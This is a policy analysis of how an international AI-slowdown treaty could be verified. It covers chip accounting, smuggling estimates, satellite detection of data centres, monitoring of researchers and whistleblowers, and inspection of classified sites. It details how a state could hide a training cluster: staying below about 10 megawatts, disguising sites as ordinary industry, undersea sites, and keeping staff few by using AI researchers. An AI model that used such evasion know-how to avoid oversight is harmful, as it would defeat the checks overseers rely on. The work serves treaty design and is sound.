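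Chips that China makes itself are a separate difficulty. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, expected Huawei to use up its TSMC dies and turn to SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker. It calculated that SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies a month with at most 20,000 wafers, the silicon discs from which dies are cut. A conservative estimate put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month or more.

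The locations of SMIC's plants are known, but American inspectors would be checking production records kept by the other side. Suppose a plant makes a million dies a month and reports that half of them work, when the true share is 55 per cent. It would have 50,000 unreported working dies a month, or about 15,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors on the factory floor could catch this by counting parts at each stage and watching workers destroy the defective ones. They could also compare the number of dies with deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and which comes mostly from outside China. Stockpiles would make that comparison less reliable, and Huawei built up a year's supply after news leaked of an American plan to restrict the memory.

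Chinese inspectors would face a larger version of the same problem, since the United States holds about three-quarters of the world's capacity and its partners make most of the chips.

### Smuggling as a test of the accounts

Since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep its most advanced chips out of China, so smuggling is a practical test of how well chips can be accounted for. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, was about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

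They estimated the figure in two ways. First they added up the alleged cases in indictments and press reports (about 282,000 H100-equivalents) and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Then they multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each probably sold. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, which are reasonably close for a black market. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. The analysts assumed it was between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

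Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports. Nvidia's inventory of the company's sites accounted for about 86,000, leaving at least about 50,000 not accounted for.

Following individual shipments is slower. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had gone through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, the price of roughly 430 H100s. C4ADS also found chips bundled into larger contracts, and most of the institutions buying them had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

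Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and most of them probably run in ordinary commercial data centres that the Chinese government could list if it wanted to. But the United States would not know how many chips to expect. China could declare 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, more than the United States had documented, and still withhold 200,000.

### Chips without an address

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's records to estimate how many AI chips are unaccounted for. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. (The unit is probably H100-equivalents, since 660,000 of those were about 3 per cent of the stock.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners, including small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many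 of these, leaving around a million chips. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Ownership records do not show where chips are. Epoch AI had traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, though it had looked only for the biggest sites. The records may also be out of date, because a chip smuggled from Malaysia to Shenzhen can still be listed under its first buyer. A million untraced chips could fill ten clusters of 100,000, so records alone would not reassure a suspicious government.

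### Finding the buildings

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually sits outdoors. Epoch AI considers this equipment a key reason large sites can be found. Free satellite pictures show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. In sharper images, analysts can identify the type of cooling and count the units and sometimes their fans. Epoch AI uses these details to estimate the power available to the computers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also follows the growth of such sites. Outsiders can estimate the capacity of Chinese sites too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

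A secret site might be much smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what would be visible at different sizes:

- A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43 per cent of larger ones, so an array of towers beside a small building looks odd.
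- With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

They conclude that outsiders could find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody had tried to hide them, but that smaller ones would be much harder to find.

The 10-megawatt boundary rests on a small test of a program that Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample therefore provides little evidence about sites of 5 or 8 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they relied on a single analysis of public information and that intelligence agencies might find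 smaller sites.

A program with a perfect hit rate could still raise false alarms. If a country had 500,000 sizeable buildings and the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would have to rule out 500 buildings.

Electricity records could narrow the list of possible secret sites. A training cluster draws power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But steady loads of 10 megawatts are fairly common. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand. The utility might also refuse to share its records if its government were running the secret site, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

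Other signals are weaker. A training cluster's most distinctive data traffic stays inside the building, so intercepting its outside connections may reveal little. Seismic sensors can detect the vibration of cooling equipment, even underground, but someone must first suspect a site and place the sensors nearby.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, points to the suppliers of everything in a data centre besides the chips. Their public statements and private paperwork could reveal a site even if the chips had arrived unrecorded. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking the design of declared buildings for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, and searching news reports and social media for signs of construction. They expect satellite images and public information to work best when inspectors can visit a suspicious site. Builders, electricians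 and truck drivers might also disclose a site's existence, though a smaller site employs fewer of them.

### Sites that a state has tried to hide

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that other countries could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They call this range highly uncertain because it depends on what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining their methods, and agencies do not publish that.

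*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the seabed as a possible hiding place for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. An undersea cable could deliver the 150 to 200 megawatts required, seawater would cool the chips, and satellites would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water.

Repairs would be the main obstacle to hiding a data centre at sea. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, 100,000 chips would suffer about 47 a day, and many faults in such clusters need a technician who can unplug a part or clean a fibre. Construction would also be easy to notice, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cable, and commercial ships broadcast their positions. Teague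 and colleagues therefore think that a cheating state would be more likely to choose an underground site or one disguised as ordinary industry. A large hidden cluster on land would have the same interruptions, so it would need a maintenance crew coming and going for as long as it ran, and any member of that crew might reveal it.

An intelligence agency could train a model in a data centre it already owns, where guards, a large power supply and many computers are expected. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states may refuse to let anyone count the AI chips in sensitive military data centres. Anyone can find the NSA's Utah data centre on a satellite image, but the image will not show whether the machines inside are storing intercepted communications or training a model. Finding such a site helps only if inspectors can check what the machines are doing without exposing the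 site's secrets.

Satellites reveal most about a data centre while it is being built, so a government that saw an agreement coming could also avoid some scrutiny by finishing construction before the agreement took effect. Barnett, who works at MIRI, expects that some states might stockpile chips beforehand too.

### Estimates of what would stay hidden

Under Plan A, the policy that the AI Futures Project recommends in its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China would try to locate all existing chips. They would also take joint control of new chips and move both old and new ones into data centres that each side could audit. The group expects the search to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text. Most chips are in data centres too big to hide, and investigators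 could trace the rest through the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and others.

In its supplement on secret projects, the group estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of cheating. The group is 80 per cent confident that the true figure lies in this range, assuming both countries act competently.

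A researcher at MIRI, discussing the institute's draft treaty, guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would slip through, and added that nobody knows.

Most of the gap between these estimates comes from the different years they refer to. *AI 2040* projects about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so 0.1 to 1.4 per cent would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The hidden project in its scenario has about 500,000. If the MIRI guess refers to the stock of about 20 million at the end of 2025, it is 0.05 to 2.5 per cent of the world's compute, which largely overlaps with the range in *AI 2040*.

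The estimates also measure different things. The AI Futures Project estimates how much one country could divert before anyone had clear proof, so a programme could fall within its range even if American intelligence strongly suspected it. The MIRI guess covers all the chips that escape, whoever holds them and whether or not they are in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 to 100,000 is for a single building, and a state might have several.

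Alexander treats the missing 1.5 per cent as a share of China's own chips, which makes the problem sound smaller than it does in the supplement, where the percentages are shares of the world's compute. China has between 9 and 15 per cent of the world's compute, depending on the source, so diverting 1.4 per cent of the world's total would mean hiding between a tenth and a sixth of China's. A diversion that large would leave a noticeable gap in the Chinese accounts, which is some reason to think that the top of the range would be hard to reach.

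However, smuggled chips worth about 3 per cent of the world's stock entered China while the United States was trying to stop them. That is twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The comparison is loose, since under Plan A both governments would police sales and open their data centres, but it still makes 0.1 per cent seem optimistic.

Supporters of Plan A call its verification trustless, meaning that it works even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, because each government would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of how much compute it has. The objection is serious for existing chips, because a false declaration would distort every later count. It is less serious for new chips if inspectors are present at the factory.

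### How long hidden chips would need

Whether 10,000 hidden chips are alarming depends on what they could train. At 10^15 operations per second and 40 per cent use, as in the earlier example, they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

Hardware running at 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second would take about three days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP and about eight years to complete one of 10^27 FLOP.

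| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Published proposals set their limits at very different points in this table. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four named a limit for training runs. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set the ban at 10^27 and would require a licence from 10^25.

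A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could break MIRI's limit in about three days. Nobody could realistically detect the run and respond in that time, so the parties would have to find the chips before anyone switched them on. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the same site would need eight years, and even a site ten times as large would need more than nine months. A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it permits larger training runs. *A Narrow Path* would allow the earlier example of a frontier run, at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, if the developer had a licence.

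Breaking a low limit would not by itself put an agency at the frontier. A secret programme with 10,000 H100-equivalents might violate the treaty within days, but it would need about 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to complete a 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP training run that 100,000 chips finish in 100 days. The labs could already have trained such a model before the pause.

Two of the proposals also limit the speed of a cluster. The cap in *A Narrow Path* is 10^19 FLOP per second, equal to 10,000 H100s at their peak. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is about the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher. MIRI would monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. No satellite could detect a cluster that small, so MIRI's draft depends much more on sales records, inspectors and informants.

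### How better methods shrink the site

All these times assume that the agency trains models the way developers do now. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute. According to Barnett, estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. The rate is hard to estimate partly because nobody observes it directly. One method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses as a check, is to look for models that match an earlier model's abilities with less training compute than any model before them.

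Even the slower rate of improvement can make a search much harder. A run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days would need about 33,000 after one year of threefold improvement, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. In just over two years, a site that would be difficult to hide would become small enough for satellites to start missing it. With 60-fold improvement a year, this would take about seven months.

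More efficient chips have a similar effect. A satellite can detect the equipment for removing about 10 megawatts of heat, but newer chips do more work for the same electricity. If chips became twice as efficient, a 10-megawatt building would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

An agency may not need to train a model from scratch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. For the 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP run, 1 per cent is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete in about 100 days. Distillation also saves compute, and an operator can get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, which no limit on training would cover. MIRI's draft partly addresses this with a separate, lower limit of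 10^23 FLOP on further training. But an agency that had copied a model before the agreement could probably adapt it in a building that overhead images would not distinguish from a supermarket.

The date of the agreement also matters, because a state that can hide a fixed share of the world's chips can hide more of them as the stock grows. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. One per cent of it was about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year, and would be about 600,000 a year later if the stock tripled again. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of restraint between rivals, similarly finds that each side's potential to break out grows with its installed compute, even when the visible gap between their AI systems stays the same.

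A slowdown could itself keep monitoring useful for longer, because a secret programme with fewer published methods to copy would have to test its own ideas on whatever chips it had hidden. The AI Futures Project would therefore let declared compute grow while holding back improvements in algorithms, because ideas, unlike chips, spread to secret projects.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* disagreed about whether this would be enough. One objected that researchers could still publish their discoveries, and would probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware. If so, finding large buildings would eventually stop being useful. In Barnett's extreme case, a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and limits on compute would probably no longer work at all. A second reader thought such an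 algorithm unlikely, estimating that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of compute to begin with. In that case, a secret programme with 10,000 chips would improve slowly on its own.

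## What monitoring of research and researchers could reveal

A secret programme with few chips would need better methods. Researchers have found many of the best methods on small machines, so tracking chips does little to stop that kind of progress. Some proposals would therefore restrict AI research itself and monitor the people who do it.

### How few chips an idea needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind two openly published models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. All of them concern pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. The transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models, came out of experiments on one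 machine whose eight chips together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. A limit of 8 H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations.

A researcher at MIRI, defending the institute's draft treaty, also used the study to argue that about two thirds of the innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the treaty would leave outside declared facilities. Only 23 of the 36 papers describe their hardware. The figure holds for those, since 15 used less than 16 H100s' worth and one used exactly that much. But the other papers include ten of the twelve with the experiments that used the most computation, so the true share is probably lower. Total operations are a safer measure, because Barnett estimated them or judged them negligible for all 36 papers. Exactly two thirds took less than 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in about 18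 days.

Barnett's estimates for all the experiments on the list add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A slightly larger site, with 1,000 H100-equivalents, would be hard to tell from a supermarket in satellite images but could repeat them all in about six weeks.

However, the published experiments understate the work involved. Researchers seldom publish their failures, and many of the papers left others to show that an idea still worked in a large model. Barnett also omitted the later stages of training and unpublished work at closed labs. Experiments are also getting larger. If the trend in the data continues, the median innovation of 2028 would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. But researchers who were short of chips would find ways to economise, and Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

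A secret team would find it harder to know which ideas would work at large scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites engineers who report that many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones. With 1,000 chips, a team could produce plenty of promising ideas but would have to guess which ones merited a long training run.

### What a ban on research would cover

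MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, but not applied work in fields such as medicine and robotics. An international body would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to prohibit, and governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a private laboratory.

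Nobody has yet written a definition of forbidden research precise enough for an inspector to use. A technique that makes a translation system cheaper to train may do the same for a system that designs other AI systems, so an agency could describe much forbidden research as work on translating intercepted communications.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. People in a state programme would have little fear of prosecution by the government that employed them, but they would have far fewer outside discoveries to copy.

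### What each method could show about a classified project

Scher's catalogue lists 28 ways to check on restricted research. Seventeen apply to already declared organisations or chips, three would keep models and know-how from spreading, and the remaining eight are for finding covert projects.

Embedded auditors would work full time inside organisations that used to do frontier research, as government inspectors do at every American nuclear power plant. They could notice a secret project if it involved the company, for example if a team moved into rooms the auditors could not enter or a block of chips disappeared from the schedule. They would not see a laboratory that the NSA ran by itself. One of Scher's checks, in which inspectors read the training code used on large declared clusters, might reveal such a laboratory indirectly. If its staff tried a new method on one of those clusters, the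 inspectors could spot a technique that nobody had published. To avoid this, the agency would have to test its discoveries only on its hidden chips.

Inspectors could also interview specialists about what they had done since the restrictions began. People who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another on details. But MIRI's draft would allow a researcher's home government to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, so a member of a secret programme might have to answer in front of an official from the government that runs it. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, even though the CIA and the NSA require all their staff to take polygraph tests.

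Governments could track where leading specialists work, since there seem to be few enough of them to follow. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in papers on six leading models and estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff. An employment register could show that a well-known expert had left a publicly known job for a government department or an unknown company, but it would miss a gifted graduate whom an agency hired straight from university.

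A rival's spies could also use a register to choose whom to recruit, so governments would hesitate to share it. A 1959 American statute already lets the NSA withhold the names, titles, salaries and even the number of its employees. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include monitoring of researchers' employment, while five include protection for whistleblowers. A friendlier approach would be to pay specialists to stay in public view. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center did this by funding former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research.

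Scher suggests that financial intelligence could reveal hiring and chip rental. This would work better on a company or a criminal group than on a state, which can pay people from an already secret budget. Fifty researchers on $1 million a year each would cost $50 million, less than 0.1 per cent of the main US intelligence budget in 2024. A bank might learn more than a budget analyst, for instance if the same unknown contractor began paying several specialists.

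### Whole-lab inspection

Auditors can do much more if they are allowed to read everything. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China open their leading AI companies to each other's inspectors. Under this plan, called whole-lab inspection, inspectors would walk through offices and data centres and question employees. They would also have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing, and would see as much as the company's head of information security.

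Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, point out that most of what this monitoring requires already exists. AI companies keep logs of their experiments, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. Inspectors could have AI systems search these records for suspicious work, then investigate in person.

With such access, inspectors could enforce detailed rules. To prevent runaway self-improvement, they could examine the jobs that used the most compute, limit how long AI agents worked unsupervised, and stop AI systems from launching training runs themselves. They could measure how much each round of later-stage training improved a model, and allow such training only for approved purposes, such as medicine or making models safer. They could also check that a data centre set aside for running models could not pretrain new ones.

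Choussat and Khoja propose human inspectors in reply to sceptics who think a slowdown must wait for better monitoring hardware. The sceptics want devices that protect trade secrets and that a hostile state cannot fool. Such devices may take years to develop, since a state could extract a chip's secret keys or flip its bits with a laser. Human inspectors require no new invention, so Choussat and Khoja conclude that only political will is missing. They accept that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argue that states can already steal most of them by bribing employees or hacking the labs. They also point to the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's warheads for more than two decades.

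The claim that no new technology is needed is convincing for declared companies. A lab would struggle to hide a 100-day run on 100,000 chips from inspectors who could read its job records. Inspection would also make it harder for a government to commission secret work from a lab that had publicly paused. When Anthropic placed about six engineers inside the NSA, an inspector at the company could have noticed that their logs had changed or stopped, and could have asked where they were. The answer might have been classified, but the other government would still have known to inquire further.

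If the NSA or China's Ministry of State Security ran its own laboratory and never declared it, whole-lab inspectors would not know where to look. Choussat and Khoja's plan would then depend on chip accounting, satellite images and electricity records to find it. They think this would make a large hidden project difficult, and they may be right, but a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could escape such a search, and the innovations on Barnett's list needed far fewer.

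Inspection might even help a secret laboratory. A Chinese inspector who read OpenAI's experiment logs would learn which ideas had worked, and the inspector's government could pass them to a hidden team. Choussat and Khoja reply that the labs' secrets leak anyway, which is fair while the companies are racing and staff move freely between them. During a slowdown, the labs would have time to improve their security, but inspection would remain a way for secrets to leak.

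### Journals that go quiet and specialists who disappear

Outsiders have sometimes inferred a secret programme from what scientists stopped publishing. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, looked through recent foreign physics journals and found nothing about nuclear fission. Fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. He concluded that the Americans had made the work secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

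Flyorov was right about the Americans, but the same evidence could have misled him. According to *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a letter to *Physics Today*, he had found no mention of fission in American, British or German journals. Germany did have a secret uranium project, whose reports were so restricted that their authors could not keep copies, but it never built a working reactor. Soviet nuclear physics had gone quiet as well. The research had stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists were doing other war work, according to a New York Review of Books review of a history of the Soviet bomb. A foreigner who reasoned as Flyorov did might have concluded that the Soviet Union had a serious bomb project when it barely had one.

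The physicist Leo Szilard was asking colleagues to withhold fission results in early 1939, and by mid-1940 American scientists were voluntarily holding papers back, about two years before the army took over the bomb project. An observer who noticed the missing papers in 1940 could have correctly inferred that the Americans were worried about a bomb, but not that they were already building one on a large scale.

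Silence is useful evidence only if it would be surprising without a secret programme. In terms of odds,

odds after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence with a programme ÷ chance of silence without one).

Suppose Flyorov had put the chance of an American bomb programme at 20 per cent. Suppose also that silence was 90 per cent likely with a programme and 30 per cent likely even without one, because the war had drawn physicists into other work. The silence would then have tripled the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, raising the chance of a programme to about 43 per cent, which was enough to justify a closer look. Soviet spies supplied better evidence. They had been reporting on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941, and it is unclear how much difference Flyorov's letter made on its own.

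Silence from an AI lab is much less surprising. The Institute for Progress notes that companies now disclose very little about their methods, although in 2020 OpenAI published details of how it had built GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published detailed research on scaling. Suppose a lab with no secret government work has a 90 per cent chance of saying nothing, and a lab with such work has a 95 per cent chance. An observer who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a lab was doing secret work would then raise that estimate only to 21 per cent if the lab said nothing. If a treaty forbade the publication of restricted research, silence would suggest that a lab was complying.

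The disappearance of particular people from public work is better evidence, though still weak. If investigators followed 5,000 specialists and 4 per cent left public work each year for ordinary reasons, such as retirement or a job at a secretive start-up, that would be 200 people. A secret project that recruited 50 others would raise the total to 250. Investigators might notice the increase, but four out of five names would be false leads, and a project that recruited only ten would be indistinguishable from normal variation. Investigators could also look for patterns, such as several experts in the same narrow subject who left within a few months and moved to the same town. But an agency that expected this could recruit slowly and have its new employees keep publishing harmless papers.

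### Reporting a classified project from the inside

A member of a secret programme could reveal its purpose as well as its existence, as defectors did with Biopreparat. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, a fifth of them from intelligence. Nearly all seemed to have acted at least partly for moral reasons, and at least two thirds first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But half of them first complained to someone inside the organisation. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end, it lasted a median of three years. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The sample leaves out people who spoke up but were ignored and people who knew but kept quiet, so it can't show how likely an insider is to speak.

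American law lets intelligence employees complain, but only to other parts of the American government. A 1998 statute allows an employee or contractor to take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and, through that office, to the congressional intelligence committees. Urgent concerns include violations of law but exclude "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters." If no American statute forbade a secret training run, an official's complaint that the run broke a promise to China might count only as a difference of opinion. Even a qualifying complaint can be delayed. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had judged it urgent and credible.

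An employee who goes to outsiders risks prison. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, giving defence secrets to someone not entitled to them carries up to ten years, and passing them to a foreign government can bring a life sentence. American courts have not accepted the defence that a disclosure served the public interest. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to more than five years for sending journalists a single report on Russian hacking. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, had complained about a surveillance programme through the approved channels before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors brought charges that carried up to 35 years in prison, then dropped them in 2011 when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

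Other countries are at least as strict. In Britain, it is an offence for a member of the intelligence services to disclose anything about the work without authority, and there is no public-interest defence. In 2016 Chinese state television reported that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a former technician at an institute that worked on codes, to death for selling secrets abroad.

MIRI's draft treaty would forbid governments from punishing whistleblowers or their relatives, and would treat doing so as a separate violation. A government that was already hiding a laboratory would have little reason to respect that clause, so the promise of asylum would matter more. A 1949 US law offers something similar by letting the CIA bring up to 100 people a year into the country with their immediate families. But an insider would first have to leave their own country, and agencies restrict and monitor the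 foreign travel of people who know their most important secrets.

Money might persuade some insiders to report a secret state programme. The US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information produces, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret state programme would produce no fine to share, so an AI treaty would need its own reward fund.

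*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting employees read parts of their employer's declarations, so that they would recognise a false one. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, and if everybody attended, an employer could not tell who had asked for a meeting. But a government would have to give inspectors a list of staff, and it would leave out the people in a programme it had never declared.

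Scher also wants national leaders to announce that joining a covert project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered employees to report any activity that might fall outside the agency's charter, and the replies filled nearly 700 pages. Such an order can uncover what an agency has hidden from its own government, but it would do little to expose a project that the government had secretly commissioned.

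### When AI does the research

Interviews, employment registers and whistleblower channels all depend on a programme having enough people for one of them to give it away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each insider had a 1 per cent chance of exposing a programme in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people would do so is 1 − 0.99^*n*:

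| People who know the secret | Chance of exposure within a year |
|---|---|
| 300 | 95% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 5 | 5% |

The 1 per cent figure is an assumption, and colleagues influence one another. The real drop might be steeper, because an agency that needed only five people could choose the five it trusted most.

AI is already taking over work that such a programme would otherwise need people for. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Institute for Progress describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models spent several days on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent in a similar time. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. METR, an organisation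 that measures what AI systems can do, predicts in a simple forecast that AI will perform more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

Scher argues that a secret programme, which until recently needed both experts and chips, needs only the chips once the agency has a model that can do the research. The agency would not have to hire known specialists away from public jobs, and its few human employees could use AI to keep publishing ordinary papers under their own names. People would still have to give the orders and maintain the machines, but a technician who replaces faulty parts may not know what the machines are used for.

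Scher considers preventing the creation or spread of AI systems that can do AI research, for instance by limiting code to 5 per cent of the training data. That would have been easier before models wrote most of Anthropic's code and agencies ran some of them on their own networks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden research and report it. An agency could try to remove this behaviour from its copy, but the people who did so would know what they were helping to hide, and one of them might disclose it.

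Automated researchers also need chips, and a secret programme has to divide its chips between running them and running experiments. Each copy of a trillion-weight model needs about 16 H100s. A hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could use half of them to run 31 copies, each working on many tasks at once, and the other half for experiments. Running more copies would require a larger site. Governments that could no longer watch a few thousand human experts would therefore depend more on finding hidden chips.

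## Inspecting classified sites without exposing their secrets

Inspectors can find a cluster of chips without knowing what the chips are doing. Suppose the NSA has declared a guarded building with 10,000 H100-equivalents and uses them to translate intercepted messages, which the agreement permits. China wants evidence that nobody is training a forbidden model there, but the NSA cannot simply let Chinese officials inspect the building. MIRI's draft treaty includes lighter checks, but whether they could satisfy a distrustful rival depends on how much an inspector needs to know.

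### What the inspector needs and what the host must hide

An inspector has to confirm that, since the last check, nobody has used these chips for a training run above the agreed limit, or for part of a run spread over several sites. To do that, the inspector needs to know roughly how much computing the chips could have done and what most of it was for, but not which languages the agency translates or what its analysts conclude.

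The agency has to protect its targets (whose messages it reads), its methods (how it obtains and decodes them) and its capacity (how much it can read, and how quickly). An inspector doesn't need to know the targets or most of the methods. Capacity is harder to hide, because the inspector's calculation starts with the number of chips. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, which is about three-quarters of a word. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s could therefore translate up to 1.3 trillion words a day. The actual figure could be much lower, but a rival who saw this upper limit double within a year would learn something about the agency's plans.

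A lower limit puts more of the host's secrets at risk, because inspectors have to account for more of the site's work to rule out a violation. In a year, the same chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, would use 0.8 per cent of that, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the site's work. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use nearly 80 per cent, so they could rule it out by accounting for a little over a fifth of the work.

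### Why a state may refuse an inspection it would pass

Inspection access that reassures one side can also help it attack or outcompete the other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the trade-off between transparency and security and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. They found this trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

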